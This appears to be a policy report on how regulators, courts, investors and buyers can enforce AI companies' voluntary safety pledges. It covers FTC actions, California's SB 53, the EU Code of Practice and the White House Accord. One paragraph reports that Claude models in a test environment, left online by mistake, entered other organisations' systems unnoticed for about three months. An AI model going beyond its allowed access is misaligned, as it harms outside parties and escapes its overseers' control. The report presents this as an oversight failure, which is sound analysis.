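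The FTC usually orders the company to stop the practice, often with years of outside assessments. It generally can't impose a fine for a first deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting money back for consumers through the courts. Once a company is under an order, each violation can bring a fine of more than $50,000. Facebook settled a case about its privacy promises without a fine in 2011, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order. A first case against an AI company might therefore matter mostly because it could lead to an order that exposes the company to fines for later violations.

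### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the Accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, the agency had taken its first steps in the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. So the FTC did not open the investigation to enforce the Accord, although it could still ask about statements the companies have made since.

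In October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legally binding demands for documents. Curi (2026) first reported the demands in *Scoop*, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) confirmed them. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wants records of security incidents and safeguards, along with some marketing materials. With both the records and the marketing materials, investigators could compare what a company told the public with what its engineers knew. The FTC also reportedly plans to question senior executives and send demands to other AI companies.

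*AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which such a comparison could be revealing. Anthropic told its Claude models in the instructions for a set of tests that they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had left the test machines connected. For about three months, nobody noticed that the models had entered other organisations' systems. If a company had advertised its testing as secure during such a period, the logs could help show that the advertisement was false. The instruction itself can't be deceptive in the legal sense, because it is addressed to a model rather than to consumers.

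At the start of October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). It does not appear to have charged Anthropic or OpenAI since. States can also enforce their own consumer protection laws. Engadget reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under such laws on 14 October.

### State laws on safety frameworks

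In 2025, California turned a common voluntary promise into a legal duty. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and its strictest rules cover those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Since January 2026, these large developers have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

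The law therefore prohibits a company from quietly breaking a promise but still allows it to withdraw one. A company could lower its own danger thresholds in June and explain why in July without breaking the law. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, broadly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A promise to seal test environments might not be covered unless the company presents sealing as protection against a catastrophe.

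California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 53 minutes, so the publicity and having to hand over documents in a lawsuit would probably hurt it more than the fine.

An early dispute shows that the wording of a framework still matters. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking abilities as high, and The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation.

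New York's RAISE Act is similar and applies from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Future of Life Institute notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. This requirement comes closer to the Accord's third promise and would give outsiders a better chance of discovering that a company is not following its framework.

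### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not they have made any promises. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they are meeting those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of the most capable models, who promise to write a safety framework, assess severe risks and report serious incidents.

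A company that signs the Code knows better what the regulator expects and, according to the European Commission, has less paperwork. The Commission can also take a company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, and may face more questions. About two dozen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

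Signatories don't have to publish their safety frameworks in full, so Mistral's lack of a public one does not prove that it has broken the Code.

The duties on models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, test models itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines yet.

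These powers also limit what a company can gain by withdrawing. A signatory that leaves the Code is still bound by the Act unless it also leaves the European market. This makes the Code stronger than the other pledges, but because its signatories are the least free to ignore it, it offers little evidence about purely voluntary promises.

### Investors and large buyers

Shareholders misled by a false safety claim may also sue. To win under American securities law, they must generally show that the company made a false statement about something important, knew it was false or was reckless about the truth, and thereby caused them a loss. General statements of principle rarely meet this test. Investors sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code, but in 2017 an appeals court rejected the claim because it regarded the code as aspirational.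 A company would take a greater legal risk by falsely stating that an auditor had approved a specific control.

Buyers can write a pledge into a contract, as oil companies in Iraq do with the security companies' code. The seller is then contractually bound to comply, even if the pledge itself is voluntary. But a powerful customer may want fewer safeguards, and a company can lose business by keeping its promise. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic lost a contract with the Pentagon because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

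### The dispute over the White House Accord

Supporters of the Accord argue that it combines flexible rules with a legal backstop. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes that companies can choose their auditors without government licensing and adapt their controls as models change. It argues that the FTC could punish a company that broke its public promises. After an accident, the auditor's reports could also help a court distinguish recklessness from bad luck.

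Critics object that the Accord's text has no deadlines or penalties. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that it is unclear how and when anyone would deal with a breach. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who supports the Accord, said it "sets forth expectations", according to The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

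The criticism about deadlines is now partly out of date because the companies agreed to five milestones in December. How far the law serves as a backstop depends on the promise.

| Route | What it could reach in the Accord | Possible cost to the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | False claims, such as that an auditor has tested the controls | An order, with fines if the company breaks it | Vague promises and open withdrawal |
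| California's SB 53 | Controls and audits that a company writes into its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | The company sets its own thresholds and can change them |
| EU AI Act | Nothing directly, though its duties overlap with the Accord's | Up to 3 per cent of revenue or €15 million | A breach of the Accord may not breach the Act |
| Investors | False statements that cause shareholders a loss | Damages | Courts tend to dismiss general principles as aspirations |
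| Buyers | Any promise that they put in a contract | Loss of the contract, or damages | Buyers may not ask, or may want fewer safeguards |

Supporters are right that a signatory takes a legal risk if it lies about its compliance. The risk is much smaller if the signatory hires a weak auditor and describes the arrangement truthfully. Most of the Accord's gaps allow the second kind of conduct, and courts are unlikely to close them by defining "independent" or "robust".

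The Cato Institute asks which agency would decide whether controls are robust, whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed the Accord. Courts might come to treat the Accord's practices as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that would take years of lawsuits.

The institute also worries that the government has too much discretion, nearly the opposite of the critics' complaint. In June, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to order its suspension, citing national security. The government can evidently stop a model when it wants to, but no rule connects this power to the Accord, so a company can't know whether keeping its promises will protect it or whether breaking them will have consequences.

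Enforcement would also depend on officials close to the pledge. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the meeting at which the companies signed the Accord and belongs to the White House's AI task force. Trump has said that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". This threat may keep companies cautious, but an administration that has presented the Accord as a success would decide whether to act.

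The Accord created neither an independent regulator for AI models nor a dedicated oversight body, though both ideas were under discussion before the signing. Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) mentioned a report in the summer that the White House might consider the first, and noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive had called for the second.

### Whether legal risk makes companies promise less

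If a broken promise can lead to a lawsuit, a company's lawyers will want it to promise less. Let *g* be the goodwill that a promise brings, and *q* the chance that keeping it later becomes so expensive that the company breaks it. With *p* for the chance of detection and *s* for the penalty, as before, the company makes the promise if

*g* > *q* × *p* × *s*.

Suppose that a company gains 5 from making a promise (*g*), has a 40 per cent chance of breaking it (*q*), and faces a 25 per cent chance of being penalised if it does (*p*). If the only penalty is bad publicity that costs the company 10, the expected penalty is 1, and the company makes the promise. If a new law raises the cost to 60, the expected penalty is 6, and the company does not make the promise. A company with only a 10 per cent chance of breaking the promise would still make it under the new law, because its expected penalty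 is 1.5. Legal risk therefore mostly removes promises that companies doubt they can keep. Some of those are insincere, but others are ambitious goals that would have done some good even if the company had fallen short.

Anthropic's documents fit this pattern. The company covers its duties under California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents and keeps its more ambitious goals and recommendations in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 of the policy also appeared less than two months after the law took effect. But Anthropic says it separated the documents to keep the policy focused on its most important measures, and it blames competition for the end of the pause promise. OpenAI added its clause about competitors five months before California passed the law, so fear of that law is unlikely to explain the clause.

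Lawmakers can reduce the problem by not fining companies for honest mistakes about their frameworks and by setting minimum contents for those frameworks. California already exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their thresholds and safeguards, but it lets them choose how demanding the thresholds are. If a law set some of the thresholds itself, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk simply by promising less.
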